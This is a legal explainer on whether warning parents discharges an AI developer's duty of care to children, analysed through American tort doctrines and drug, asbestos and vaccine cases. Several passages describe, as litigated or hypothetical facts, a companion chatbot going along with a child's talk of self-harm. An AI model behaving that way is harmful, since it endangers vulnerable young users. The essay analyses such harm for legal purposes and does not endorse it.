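# Can Warning a Parent Discharge an AI Developer's Duty of Care Toward a Child?

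## What a duty of care is, and what it means to discharge it

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. It belongs to tort law, the branch of civil law that lets people claim money from those who wrongfully harmed them. Drivers owe a duty of care to other people on the road, and manufacturers owe one to the people who use their products. Discharging a duty means satisfying it in full.

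Some families have sued over harm that followed their children's use of AI products. The company they sue may have trained the AI model (the developer), offered a product built on one (the deployer), or done both. It may argue that it warned the parent, or that the parent should have supervised the child. Makers of swimming pools, toys and humidifiers have made the same argument in American courts. Lawyers can mean at least three different things by this argument, and which one they mean may determine whether the child recovers full damages, partial damages or nothing.

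American tort law is mostly state law, so the rules vary, but two sets of documents make it easier to follow. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which state courts often adopt. California also has official civil jury instructions, which a task force wrote so that an average juror could understand them. The Judicial Council of California (2026) keeps them up to date.

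### Negligence and strict liability

Most tort claims are for negligence, meaning carelessness that causes harm. The open textbook LibreTexts' *Negligence* lists four elements that a claimant has to establish: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation, and damages. VCU Pressbooks' *Negligence Torts* gives the example of a painter whose bucket falls on a homeowner's car. The homeowner can claim the cost of the damage, but would have had no claim if the bucket had fallen on the painter's own car, even though the painter would have been just as careless.

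A company breaches its duty of care when it fails to take a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. That precaution might be a warning, a test before release, or a limit on what the product does. The duty to warn is therefore one part of the duty of care, and a company can fulfill it and still be in breach for omitting another precaution.

A claimant does not have to show that the company was the only cause of the harm. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in the harm remains responsible even if another person's conduct was also a substantial factor. A negligent company therefore does not escape responsibility merely because a parent's lapse contributed to the harm.

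Product cases have a second route, strict liability, in which the claimant need not prove carelessness. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) explains that the inquiry shifts from the defendant's conduct to whether the product was defective. The classic statement of the rule is section 402A of the second Restatement, from 1965, reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. A business that sells a dangerously defective product is liable for the physical harm it causes, even if the business took all possible care, and even if the injured person never bought anything from it. That last point matters a good deal for children, because an adult has usually bought the product or, with an app, set up the account.

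Open Casebook points out that a claimant in strict liability must still prove a defect, causation and damage, and that products can hurt people even when they work exactly as they should. The maker therefore does not pay for every accident. For example, a driver who crashes a car with no defect into a shop has no claim against the carmaker.

Courts disagree about whether a chatbot is a "product", so it is partly unsettled how much of this applies to AI. If a chatbot is not a product, strict liability does not apply, but negligence still does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the two bodies of law already provide the basic tools for addressing harms from AI-driven products, and need to be adapted more than replaced.

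### Failure to warn and design defect

Lawyers sort product defects into manufacturing, design and warning defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a flaw in the glass of a soda bottle. Design and warning defects matter more for AI. Under section 2 of the third Restatement (1998), a product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe. A product has a warning defect, the basis of a failure-to-warn claim, when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided those risks, and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe.

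The tests for defective design differ somewhat between states. California allows two, which its Supreme Court set out in *Webb v. Special Electric Company, Inc* (2016). A design is defective if the product was less safe in a foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The second is a version of the risk-utility test, which weighs the harm that a safer design would prevent against what that design would cost. The third Restatement rejects consumer expectations as a separate test.

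In a failure-to-warn claim, the fault lies in what the maker did or did not tell people, not in the product. A warning to a parent can therefore satisfy the duty to warn and leave a design claim untouched. Suppose a companion chatbot (one designed to sustain a social or emotional relationship with its user) goes along with a thirteen-year-old's talk of self-harm. The company had sent the child's mother a clear message about this very risk, and she had read and understood it. If the law lets the company warn her instead of the child, the failure-to-warn claim is weak. But the chatbot still produces the same replies, and the warning to her does not settle whether the company could reasonably have trained the model to respond differently. According to LawShelf, a legal education site, the general rule is that an effective warning prevents liability only when the product is not otherwise defective.

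A warning may still have some bearing on design. A consumer who has read the warning may expect less safety, and if people follow it, a safer design has less harm left to prevent. Both effects depend on someone being able to act on the warning.

A claimant who alleges failure to warn must also prove causation, which means showing that the missing warning mattered. Notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) cite a 2010 decision for the point that a maker is not liable if the injury would have happened even with adequate warnings. A developer could therefore try to show that no message to the parent would have changed anything, because the child was using the chatbot alone at night on a phone. That argument might well defeat the failure-to-warn claim, but it would also be good evidence that the safeguard belonged in the product.

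According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who led the drafting of the third Restatement on product liability, later came to believe that lawyers had made too much of the difference between design defects and warning defects. They reasoned that both kinds of claim are about a precaution the maker did not take. This seems right, but it gives little help to a company that relies on its warning, because if warnings and safer designs are both precautions, taking one does not show that it was reasonable to omit the other.

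### Three meanings of "we warned the parent"

Blaming the parents is perhaps the most common defence tactic in product cases about young children, according to Advocate Magazine's *Products-liability cases involving children*, an article addressed to claimants' lawyers. In court the tactic can take any of these forms:

1. **The company satisfied its duty.** On this argument there was no breach, because telling the parent was all that the duty to warn required. It is the only one of the three that is properly about discharge. In *Webb*, a warehouse worker with a fatal cancer had sued a company that brokered raw asbestos to a pipe manufacturer. The court accepted that such a supplier can discharge its duty to warn through an informed buyer, provided it reasonably relies on that buyer to pass the warning on, and it put the burden of proof on the supplier. It also noted that it was expressing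 no view on design defects.

2. **The parent broke the chain of causation.** Here the company may have breached its duty, but says that the parent's later conduct is a superseding cause, one that ends its liability. Ordinary, foreseeable carelessness is not enough for that.

3. **The parent bears part of the fault.** This is comparative fault, the division of responsibility among several people, usually in percentages. The company remains liable and argues about its share.

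Suppose a child's damages are $1 million. If the company satisfied its duty to warn, it pays nothing on the failure-to-warn claim, but it may still owe the full $1 million for a defective design. If the parent's conduct was a superseding cause, the company pays nothing on either claim. If a jury puts 30 per cent of the fault on the parent, the company pays $700,000 in a state that reduces the award by the parent's share, and the full $1 million in a state that does not. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky drew the same contrast between superseding cause and shared fault in *Carlotta v. Warner* (1985). A superseding cause relieves the defendant of all liability, whereas even a small percentage of fault can cost the defendant hundreds of thousands of dollars in a case worth millions.

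Leesa Bunch, aged eleven, was paralysed when she dived into a four-foot-deep swimming pool. The maker of the pool's liner had left it to the buyer to stick on the warning labels, and the pool's owner, an adult who was not her parent, had told her not to dive. Before trial, the judge asked whether the maker had discharged its duty by putting labels in the box for someone else to attach, and left that question to the jury, which found for the girl. The jury set her damages at about $16.1 million and assigned 5 per cent of the fault to her and 20 per cent to others who were not defendants. The California Court of Appeal, in *Bunch v. Hoffinger Industries, Inc* (2004), upheld an award of roughly $12.5 million and rejected the maker's argument that it had not legally caused the injury. The adults' part in the accident may have reduced what the maker had to pay, but it did not free the maker from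 liability. The verdict is less informative about whether the defect lay in the design or the warning, because the jurors answered a single question covering both.

In *Webb*, the jury found an asbestos supplier partly at fault even though its buyer, the pipe manufacturer Johns-Manville, had known of asbestos hazards since the 1930s. The jury assigned 49 per cent of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18 per cent to the supplier and the remaining 33 per cent to other companies. The supplier argued that selling to such an expert buyer cleared it entirely, but the California Supreme Court disagreed. If a buyer with its own research department did not automatically relieve the supplier, a parent with access to a settings page seems unlikely to relieve an AI developer, though a jury might view a well-informed parent of a small child differently.

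Courts do not always distinguish satisfying the duty from breaking the chain of causation. The notes to the failure-to-warn instruction also quote a 2008 decision that treats adequate warnings to a middleman as an "intervening cause" that extinguishes the maker's liability. The two arguments should still be kept separate, because proving that a company satisfied its duty to warn does not establish whether the parent behaved in an extraordinary way.

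### Four roles for the parent

The arguments available to the company also depend on the parent's role, and a parent may have more than one role in the same case.

A parent has to receive warnings on a baby's behalf, because a ten-month-old cannot read the label on a humidifier and an adult decides where the humidifier goes. Any dispute is then likely to be about whether the warning was good enough.

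An older child can read and uses the product personally, so the parent is at most an intermediary whom the company expects to pass on the warning or act on it. That expectation has to be reasonable. The factors in *Webb* were how grave the risk was, how likely the intermediary was to pass on the warning, and whether the company could feasibly have warned the user directly. A chatbot company would have difficulty arguing that a direct warning wasn't feasible, because its product is already in conversation with the child.

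The parent may also be a later cause of the harm, for example by giving the child a product after reading that it was unsuitable, or by ignoring an alert. This role depends on what the parent did and whether the company had reason to expect it. A parent can have this role whether or not the company warned anyone, although a warning will usually make the parent's conduct look worse.

Finally, the parent may be a party to the lawsuit, on either side. Companies try to bring parents in as co-defendants, and states treat the attempt differently. New York Appellate Digest's *Manufacturer and Seller of the Product Which Allegedly Injured Infant Plaintiff* (2020) reports that a New York appeals court dismissed a humidifier maker's claim that an injured baby's parents should contribute to the damages. In *Landis v. Hearthmark* (2013), a case about fire-starter gel, Justice Ketchum wrote for West Virginia's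 highest court that the maker could not claim contribution from the parents, but that a jury could assign them a share of the fault.

Parents are also often the ones suing. *From Dolls to Downloads* (Johnson, 2025) describes two such cases. A mother brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies* after her teenage son became dependent on chatbot characters and took his own life, and parents brought *Lemmon v. Snap* after two boys died in a high-speed crash while using a Snapchat speed filter. It matters whether a suit is about the child's loss or the parent's. California, for example, does not treat a parent's negligence as the child's own, but that rule protects the child's claim, and a parent suing for a personal loss may not be able to rely on it.

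The claim that warning a parent discharges a developer's duty therefore has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, an adequate warning to the parent leaves the child with no legal claim. That holds only if the parent was a proper person to warn in place of this particular child and the developer left out no reasonable safer design. In the weak version, the warning helps the developer but doesn't necessarily defeat every claim. It may defeat the failure-to-warn claim, shift some of the fault to the parent, or reduce the risk that a jury weighs against the cost of a safer design. Few lawyers would reject the weak version altogether. How much the warning helps the developer depends largely on what the parent could have done with it.

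## How a warning to a doctor can satisfy a drug maker's duty

Under American law, the maker of a prescription drug satisfies its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor who prescribes it, and owes the patient no separate warning. Lawyers call this the learned intermediary rule. *Using Learned Intermediary* (Rybicki and Sacks, 2025) reports that federal and state courts across the country have adopted it. The rule is a very favorable precedent for AI developers, because if a parent can fill the doctor's role, an adequate warning to the parent discharges the developer's duty to warn the child.

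### What the maker tells the doctor, and what the doctor does with it

Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a drug widely used for arthritis, every day for about four years. Aralen destroys cells in the retina in a small percentage of patients, and nobody can predict which patients. Cornish suffered extensive and permanent damage to her sight. She argued that the maker should have told her doctors to look out for symptoms, and a jury agreed and awarded her $80,000. The Eighth Circuit upheld the award in *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1967), the decision that gave the rule its name.

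The maker had argued that it had no duty to warn about such a rare reaction. Other courts had accepted that argument for over-the-counter goods, partly because a label is little use to people who don't know they are susceptible. The judges replied that Cornish had a doctor, and that a doctor who knows some patients react badly and knows the symptoms has a good chance of preventing the injury, especially when the damage comes on slowly. The maker therefore had to tell the doctor about the risk and the signs to look for.

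The maker also had to make reasonable efforts to get the warning to doctors. In 1960 it had added retinal damage to the product card that its salesmen gave them, but the jury could have found that doctors seldom looked at these cards and might miss a change in them. The maker did not write to all doctors until January 1963, the month after Cornish stopped taking the drug. The court rejected its attempt to blame her doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. If the maker had failed to make reasonable efforts to warn the doctors, it was liable whatever they did, and if it had made those efforts, it was not liable at all.

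Justice Groban (2024) set out the current version of this rule for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*. The maker must warn the doctor of any risk that is more than negligible and that the medical profession does not already know. The doctor weighs that risk against the particular patient's needs, recommends a treatment, and tells the patient enough to make an informed choice. If the doctor fails to pass the warning on, the patient has a claim against the doctor but no failure-to-warn claim against the maker.

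The rule exists mainly because the doctor can interpret the warning. A patient who received the technical information without that help might reject a lifesaving treatment. The rule determines whom the maker has to warn. Groban added that it is neither an immunity nor a defence, and a patient whose doctor received a poor warning can still sue the maker.

Section 6(d) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998) gives a more conditional version. The maker must give reasonable warnings to health-care providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm". It must also warn the patient when it knows, or has reason to know, that the providers will not be in that position. A maker therefore cannot satisfy this test just by showing that a doctor was involved.

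### Proving that a better warning would have mattered

When a warning goes through a doctor, causation may depend on both the doctor's and the patient's decisions. Michelle Himes's severe depression had worsened despite at least nine drugs, and her doctor gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times. She says she heard only about short-term memory loss, and the treatment left her with permanent brain damage and severe amnesia. Her doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even if he had known of those risks, and the device's maker argued that this testimony defeated her claim.

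The California court disagreed, because the decision to accept treatment belongs to the patient. Himes could prove causation by showing that her doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that an objectively prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment, even though the doctor still recommended it. Her own testimony about what she would have done is not conclusive, because she would be giving it with hindsight. Groban limited this objective test to prescription drugs and medical devices, and thought a prudent patient would rarely refuse a last-resort treatment that a doctor considered necessary to save their life.

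The maker's lawyer also said that the doctor had never read anything the company sent him. The court left open whether an unread warning breaks the chain of causation, a question that would also matter to an AI developer whose emails to parents go unopened.

### When the maker has to warn the user

Mass vaccination produced the first important exception. In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took Wyeth's oral polio vaccine at a community clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist gave out the vaccine. Davis showed symptoms of polio within thirty days and remained paralysed from the waist down. Wyeth's salesman had discussed a newly reported risk to adults with the medical society that organised the clinics. The company had also packed a printed notice with each bottle of 100 doses, but neither the pharmacist nor Davis read it.

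Judge Merrill (1968), in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories*, held that this was not enough, because no doctor had weighed the risk for each person. Wyeth had to make sure that warnings reached the people taking the vaccine, either by warning them itself or by requiring the medical society to. The vaccine's risk was less than one in a million, but officials had put an adult's chance of catching polio naturally in 1962 at about the same level, so adults had a real choice about whether to take it.

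A dissenting judge thought Wyeth had done its part by informing the society, which then decided to go ahead. A developer would make much the same argument about informing a parent. Merrill answered that a maker may not let its immediate buyer accept the risk on everyone else's behalf. That answer is weaker when applied to a parent, who makes many decisions for a child that a medical society could not make for an adult.

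The next case, *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), did involve a child. In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave Wyeth's vaccine to Anita Reyes, who was eight months old. The nurse had read the package insert, but the clinic's nurses did not normally pass on its warnings. Anita's mother, whose main language was Spanish, signed a form that released the state from liability and contained no warning. A jury found that the vaccine had given Anita polio, and Judge Wisdom upheld a verdict of $200,000.

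Wyeth should have warned Anita's parents or made sure the health department did. The company said it had not known how the clinic would dispense the vaccine, but its own expert witness testified that the whole industry knew how such clinics worked. The mother's signature did not protect Wyeth, because nobody can accept a risk without knowing about it. On causation, Wisdom applied a Texas presumption that people read and follow an adequate warning, which the company can rebut with evidence that they would not have. This makes causation much easier for a claimant to prove than it is under the California test.

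Critics thought the decision was dangerous. *Vaccines Product Liability*, a 1985 polemic from the Cato Institute, argues that judges were putting public health at risk to compensate a few badly injured people. For vaccines covered by its 1986 vaccine injury statute, Congress has since barred claims based only on a maker's failure to warn families directly. The underlying principle survived, and the drafters of section 6(d) used mass vaccination as their example of when a maker must warn patients directly.

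In other cases a doctor was present but had a smaller part in the decision. Carole MacDonald was 26 when she started taking Ortho's contraceptive pills, and about three years later she had a stroke that destroyed roughly a fifth of her brain tissue. The jury found that Ortho had adequately warned her gynaecologist but not her. Her leaflet mentioned abnormal blood clotting that could be fatal but never used the word "stroke". Justice Abrams (1985), in *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp*, restored the verdict in her favour. As in *Webb*, the maker's reliance on a middleman had to be reasonable. Here it was not, because a healthy woman usually takes an active part in choosing the pill, she may see the doctor about it only once a year, and the maker can easily give her written information.

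New Jersey's highest court treated advertising to patients as a further reason to require direct warnings. Women who had used Norplant, a contraceptive implant, alleged that Wyeth had promoted it to them on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* without mentioning its dangers. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.*, Justice O'Hern (1999) wrote that a company that markets a drug directly to patients can hardly claim that it cannot communicate with them. Wyeth would have owed patients no separate warning if it had dealt only with their doctors, but because it had advertised to them, both it and the doctors had duties to warn. Wyeth could still use its compliance with federal drug regulations as evidence that its warnings were adequate.

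West Virginia's highest court went further and declined to adopt the rule at all. Nancy Gellner had died on the third day after she began taking Propulsid, which her doctor had prescribed. In *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*, Chief Justice Davis (2007) found the usual justifications for the rule largely outdated. Patients now looked up drugs online, and the industry's spending on advertising to them had grown from $12 million in 1989 to nearly $2.4 billion in 2001. Davis reasoned that if makers could warn patients directly in all the cases the exceptions covered, they could do so generally, and that the state's ordinary rules for dividing liability would assign careless doctors their share. Davis also counted only 22 states whose highest court or legislature had adopted the rule, compared with published counts of up to 48 that included lower courts and federal judges'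 predictions.

A claimant should not rely too heavily on the last three decisions. The dissenting judge in the contraceptive case pointed out that nearly every other court had applied the ordinary rule to the pill. Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007), a law firm that defends companies, knew of no court outside New Jersey that had made an exception for advertising. Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All* records that Arizona's highest court adopted section 6(d) in 2016.

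But the rule's defenders don't give a developer much help either. The dissenter in the contraceptive case argued that a doctor must use professional judgment before prescribing any drug, even one the patient asks for. Defenders of the rule also argued that however much advertising makes a patient want a drug, a health-care provider still has to decide that it suits that patient. Both sides assumed that relying on the middleman makes sense only if the middleman takes an active part.

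### Could a parent take the doctor's place?

Five things about doctors seem to justify the rule: their expert knowledge, their judgment about the individual patient, their control over access to the drug, their professional duty to the patient, and their continuing contact with the patient. This list is an interpretation of the cases, and none of these courts adopted it as a test. Some of these factors matter more for certain products. Continuing contact, for example, matters most when harm builds up slowly, as the harm to Cornish's eyes did.

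Parents fall furthest short of doctors in expertise. Judge Wisdom described prescription drugs as complex medicines with varied effects, and the doctor as the expert who could assess them. A drug maker can even leave out risks that doctors already know. Most parents can understand a plain statement that a chatbot may go along with talk of self-harm, but they aren't trained to judge how likely this is or whether it becomes more likely in long conversations. The developer may not know either, in which case it has little expertise to pass on.

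Parents do much better on knowledge of the individual. A mother may know that her son has been depressed since the spring, which no warning label could account for. But in Wisdom's account, the doctor decides using knowledge of both the patient and the drug, and a parent usually has only the first.

The developer may also know things about the child that the parent doesn't. Reed Smith's *The Learned Intermediary Rule* quotes a 2022 Washington State decision in which the court reasoned that drug makers cannot write individual warnings because they lack patients' medical information. But a chatbot company may have months of the child's messages, so on some subjects it could tailor its response to the child better than the parent could.

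Parents have some control over access, which may help the developer's case, but doctors have much more. Parents can refuse to open an account or can take away a phone, whereas nobody can legally sell a patient a prescription drug without a doctor's prescription. Doctors also choose the dose and decide whether to renew it. If a thirteen-year-old can sign up alone, the parent has no comparable decision to make and may not know there is anything to decide.

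Drug makers benefit from this barrier even when someone challenges a drug's design. Under section 6(c), the design is defective only if the risks so outweigh the benefits that reasonable, informed health-care providers would not prescribe the drug to any class of patients. That lenient standard makes sense when doctors can limit a dangerous drug to the few people it helps. A developer that offers the same chatbot to everyone has a poor claim to similar leniency, because nobody decides which users it is suitable for.

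A parent's legal duty to a child also differs from a doctor's duty to a patient. It is much wider in everyday life, but it does not require the parent to study the risks of every product as a doctor must study a drug. A patient can sue for malpractice if a doctor ignores the maker's warning, but a child has no equivalent claim against a parent who overlooks an email. Treating the parent as a doctor could therefore leave the child without compensation from anyone.

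Parents see their children far more often than doctors see patients, so the once-a-year appointment that troubled Abrams is not a problem here. But a parent who lives with a child may not see what the child does with a chatbot. Cornish's doctors could have examined her eyes if the maker had told them what to look for. A parent also needs something to examine, such as a record of conversations or an alert, and needs to know which signs matter. If the developer changes the model after the parent has read the warning, and doesn't tell the parent in a way that is likely to attract attention, it repeats the mistake with the product cards.

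A developer's lawyer could reply that this comparison sets too high a standard for parents. Section 6(d) depends on whether someone is in a position to reduce the risk, and a parent who knows the child, lives in the same house and can switch the product off may well be in that position. The rule also doesn't require a medical degree. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories*, a lower appeals court treated a nurse as an intermediary because the law authorised her to prescribe and insert the implant. This is a fair argument for a six-year-old who uses a storytelling app on a parent's tablet, with the parent in the room. It is much weaker for a fifteen-year-old with a private account who, like MacDonald, uses the product personally and is easy for the company to reach.

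Court decisions in cases about children also weigh against the argument. A New York court was the first to apply the rule, in a 1948 case about a thirteen-month-old who died after receiving too large a dose of a prescription medicine. The intermediary was the doctor. In *Williams v. Lederle Laboratories* (S.D. Ohio 1984), the maker of a polio vaccine used the package insert to instruct doctors to consider the risk and convey it to the parents. In Anita Reyes's case, the maker should have warned her parents. In all three cases the parents were on the patient's side of the transaction, receiving information or deciding for a child who could not.

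A company that warns a baby's parents has warned the consumer, so it does not need the learned intermediary rule. The same is true of medicines that parents buy over the counter, because no doctor is involved and the maker has to warn the buyer. When an older child uses a chatbot alone, the developer has to justify warning the parent instead of the child. It could strengthen its case by requiring a parent's approval before the child can start, telling that parent which signs to look for, and sending an alert when they appear, none of which a notice in the terms of service would do.

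## Suppliers who rely on expert users and informed buyers

Makers of chemicals, machinery and building materials have two defences that, unlike the one for drug makers, don't require a doctor to pass on the warning. Under the sophisticated user defence, a maker need not warn people who already knew of a danger or should have known of it. Under the sophisticated intermediary defence, a supplier may rely on an informed buyer to warn the people who will use the product. Lawyers often mix up the names, but a developer needs to know which defence it is using. The user defence depends on what the injured child knew or should have known, so a parent's knowledge is irrelevant. A developer that warned a parent might be able to use the intermediary defence if it was reasonable to rely on the parent to warn the child.

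### What the injured user knew

William Keith Johnson repaired commercial air conditioners. He had taken a year-long course and held the Environmental Protection Agency's highest certificate for technicians in his trade. When he welded pipes that still contained refrigerant, the heat turned some of it into phosgene, a toxic gas, which he said had scarred his lungs. He sued American Standard, which had made one of the units, for failing to warn him. He had received a safety sheet with every purchase of refrigerant since 1997 and had sometimes read it, but he said he had not understood that he should avoid heating the refrigerant.

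In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court ruled against the technician. It considered what trained technicians as a class knew or should have known at the time of the injury, regardless of what he personally understood. A manufacturer cannot find out which technicians have forgotten their training, and people who present themselves as trained are claiming to have the knowledge that goes with it. The judges also worried that constant warnings about familiar dangers would teach people to ignore all warnings. In California the defence applies to both negligence and strict liability claims for failure to warn, although some other states allow it only in negligence.

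This test can defeat an expert's claim, but it gives a developer very little defense against a child's. A thirteen-year-old does not claim any training in chatbots, so the developer would have to show that children of that age generally know of the particular danger, for example that a chatbot may go along with talk of self-harm. A later asbestos case suggests how much evidence that would take. A man named Moran appealed to the California Court of Appeal (2016) after a jury found that he was a sophisticated user of the heat-resistant materials in boilers. According to Midpage's summary of *Moran v. Foster Wheeler Energy*, the appeal judges refused to credit him with broad scientific knowledge unless someone had generally conveyed it to his peer group. Newspaper stories about chatbot lawsuits would probably not be enough to show what children know, since their readers are mostly adults.

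The developer has a related argument that does apply to children. Nobody has to warn about an obvious danger. The court in Johnson's case cited a 1976 decision that sellers did not have to warn that slingshots can hurt people, after a child bought one and injured someone's eye. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written by lawyers who defend companies, expects AI companies to argue that a risk was open and obvious, particularly where the system had said it was not giving professional advice. The slingshot comparison seems poor, because a child can see what a slingshot does, while claimants in the AI cases argue that a chatbot's humanlike manner hides the risk.

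If the child's mother were a software engineer who knew how these models fail, her knowledge still would not count as the child's. In *Stewart v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2010), Larry Stewart was a plumber who developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, after decades on building sites where other workers sanded joint compound. Union Carbide, which had sold the asbestos to the compound's makers, wanted the jury to measure its duty to Stewart by what those makers knew or should have known. The California Court of Appeal rejected that standard. The technician in the earlier case was responsible for knowing what his own training had offered to teach him, but Stewart had never had a chance to learn about the danger. He had seen many boxes of compound but no warnings, and he assumed that a product on the market was safe.

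### When a supplier may leave the warning to the buyer

The intermediary defence grew out of section 388 of the second Restatement. It makes a supplier liable if the supplier knows that a product is likely to be dangerous, has no reason to believe that users will realise this, and does not take reasonable care to inform them. Comment n to the section covers goods that reach the user through someone else. It treats informing that person as only a means of getting the information to the user, so the supplier has to consider whether this gives "reasonable assurance" that the information will arrive.

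The drafters thought no fixed rule could settle this, so they made the supplier's obligations depend on the danger. If ignorance could cause only trivial harm, the supplier may rely on any ordinary person to pass on a warning, provided it knows nothing bad about them. If the product is highly dangerous, the supplier needs a reason to think the person is careful, such as past dealings or an excellent reputation. When the danger is very great, relying on even a careful person may not be enough, and the supplier may have to put the warning on the product itself. It should also expect that anyone who profits from the user's ignorance won't pass the warning on. One of the drafters' examples was a car lent to a man who will drive his family in it, so they were considering households as well as factories.

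The hardest test of these ideas came from Texas. Raymond Gomez was 18 when he went to work at a plant in Odessa that cleaned steel tubing by blasting it with flint. Blasting shatters flint into silica dust, some of it too fine to see, which can cause silicosis, an incurable lung disease. Humble Sand & Gravel, a family business with eight employees, sold the plant flint in bags marked with a warning that it might injure health without proper protective equipment. When Gomez asked about the label, his foreman told him he would be all right in his hood and mask. But the paper mask could not stop the finest dust, and the workers had to take off their hoods to leave the building while the air was still dusty. Gomez developed silicosis. He testified that he would never have taken the job if he had known how dangerous the dust was, and he won a judgment of about $2 million.

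The Texas Supreme Court, in *Humble Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Gomez* (2004), set the judgment aside and ordered a new trial. Humble did not have to warn employers in the blasting industry about silicosis because they had known about it for decades, but most of their workers had not. Humble argued that it could rely on employers because the law required them to protect their workers. The court rejected this argument because it would mean that no supplier ever had to warn a customer's workers. The court also had evidence that employers neglected safety. A 1974 survey of some 400 businesses had found that the breathing equipment was in "generally deplorable" condition.

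The court nevertheless set aside Gomez's judgment. A duty on Humble would apply to every flint supplier, so the court wanted to know whether warnings on bags would generally reach blasting workers and make them safer. Nobody had shown how much flint arrived in bulk or how often workers saw the bags. The court put the burden on Humble to prove that such warnings would not work.

The dissenting judges on the Texas Supreme Court found this hard to accept because the majority had conceded that a better label would have cost almost nothing and would have saved Gomez. Schwartz, Behrens and Crouse (2006), in *Getting the Sand out of the Eyes of the Law*, argued instead that sand suppliers should owe workers no warning at all, because employers had known of the risks for decades and were better placed to give one. A developer could make a similar argument about parents. But Schwartz, Behrens and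 Crouse expected workers' compensation to pay the injured worker whatever the supplier did, and a child harmed by a chatbot has no such scheme.

California's version of the defence comes from *Webb*, the asbestos case in which the jury put 18 per cent of the fault on the supplier. The California Supreme Court required the supplier to prove that it had adequately warned the buyer, or had known that the buyer was expert enough that it knew or should have known about the specific danger. The supplier also had to prove that it had actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn people further down the supply chain. The American Law Institute reports that Utah's highest court has adopted the same standard of reasonableness.

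The supplier in *Webb* had trouble meeting both requirements. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but the supplier could not show that Johns-Manville knew how much more toxic crocidolite was than other types. One of the supplier's salespeople had been telling customers that crocidolite was safer. There was also no evidence that the supplier had ever relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone, and a former employee testified that Johns-Manville had not warned its own workers before the mid-1970s.

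The judges also described a 1990 case in which the defence succeeded. A maker of ski bindings knew that its bindings might not release properly with certain untreated plastic boots. It warned a rental shop and explained how to recognise and treat the boots. The maker had no effective way to reach the renters, and the shop had its own legal duty to warn them. The shop could also remove the danger by treating the boots, which makes the case a better model for a parent than the asbestos cases. A parent who hears about a dangerous product is more likely to do something about it than to read the warning out to the child.

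### An email to a parent and a contract with a school

Suppose a company emails a father when his thirteen-year-old son opens a chatbot account. In the email, the company warns the father that the chatbot may respond badly to talk of self-harm and links to a page of settings.

The father is not an expert like Johns-Manville, so the company needs an actual warning, and a line about AI making mistakes would not identify the danger. The company also needs evidence of reliance, such as documents showing that it counted on parents when it decided how to release the product. An argument that its lawyers first thought of after the boy was hurt would not show reliance.

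The danger here is as grave as any in the asbestos cases. *Webb* suggests that a supplier of something extremely dangerous may have to take extra steps, such as asking how the intermediary passes on warnings. Similarly, a chatbot company might have to make the father confirm that he has read the message, or find out whether parents who receive it act on it.

The father is a much better intermediary than a manufacturer in one respect, because he wants to protect his son and has no commercial reason to keep quiet. But he may not open the email, and if he does, he may not know how to raise the subject. He also doesn't face the strict liability that the rental shop faced if it failed to warn its customers. The company can check how often its warnings are opened. If its records showed that only one parent in five opened the message, it would know that most of its warnings went unread, and under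 *Webb* a supplier cannot reasonably ignore facts like that.

The company's argument is weakest on whether it could have warned the user directly, because it is already in conversation with the boy, whereas suppliers of bulk materials often cannot identify the people who end up using them. Its best reply is that Texas judges distinguished between printing words on a bag and communicating a useful warning. A depressed thirteen-year-old may ignore a warning about the one thing he likes talking to. That is a good reason to warn his father as well, but a poor reason not to warn the boy.

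A school district is a much more promising intermediary if it licenses the chatbot for its pupils under a contract that describes the self-harm risk, and the company trains its teachers. The district's technical staff can set filters before any pupil logs in, much as the shop treated the boots. The contract can specify who reads the alerts and how quickly, and the company can ask for records and refuse to renew if the district ignores them. Schools have a legal duty to supervise their pupils, and a supplier may normally presume that other people will do their duty. After a year or two, the company also has experience with the district, which is the sort of positive reason for trust that comment n requires for dangerous goods. A company that emails millions of parents has no similar reason to trust any of them.

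Even so, training and knowledge do not guarantee care. The blasting companies in Texas knew about silicosis and sent men into the dust in paper masks. If the company knows that the district's alerts go to an inbox nobody reads at weekends, it can't reasonably rely on them.

The bigger problem arises when a pupil uses a school laptop at home late at night, with no teacher supervising. The closest precedent is the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Ramsey v. Georgia Southern University Advanced Development Center* (2018). Robert Ramsey handled asbestos products at a Delaware factory from 1967 to 1979, and his wife Dorothy washed his dusty uniform. She died of lung cancer in 2015. The court held that the products' manufacturers could be liable to her even though she never went near the factory. But they could protect themselves by giving the employer adequate warnings and instructions for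 washing the clothes safely. They did not have to warn her directly.

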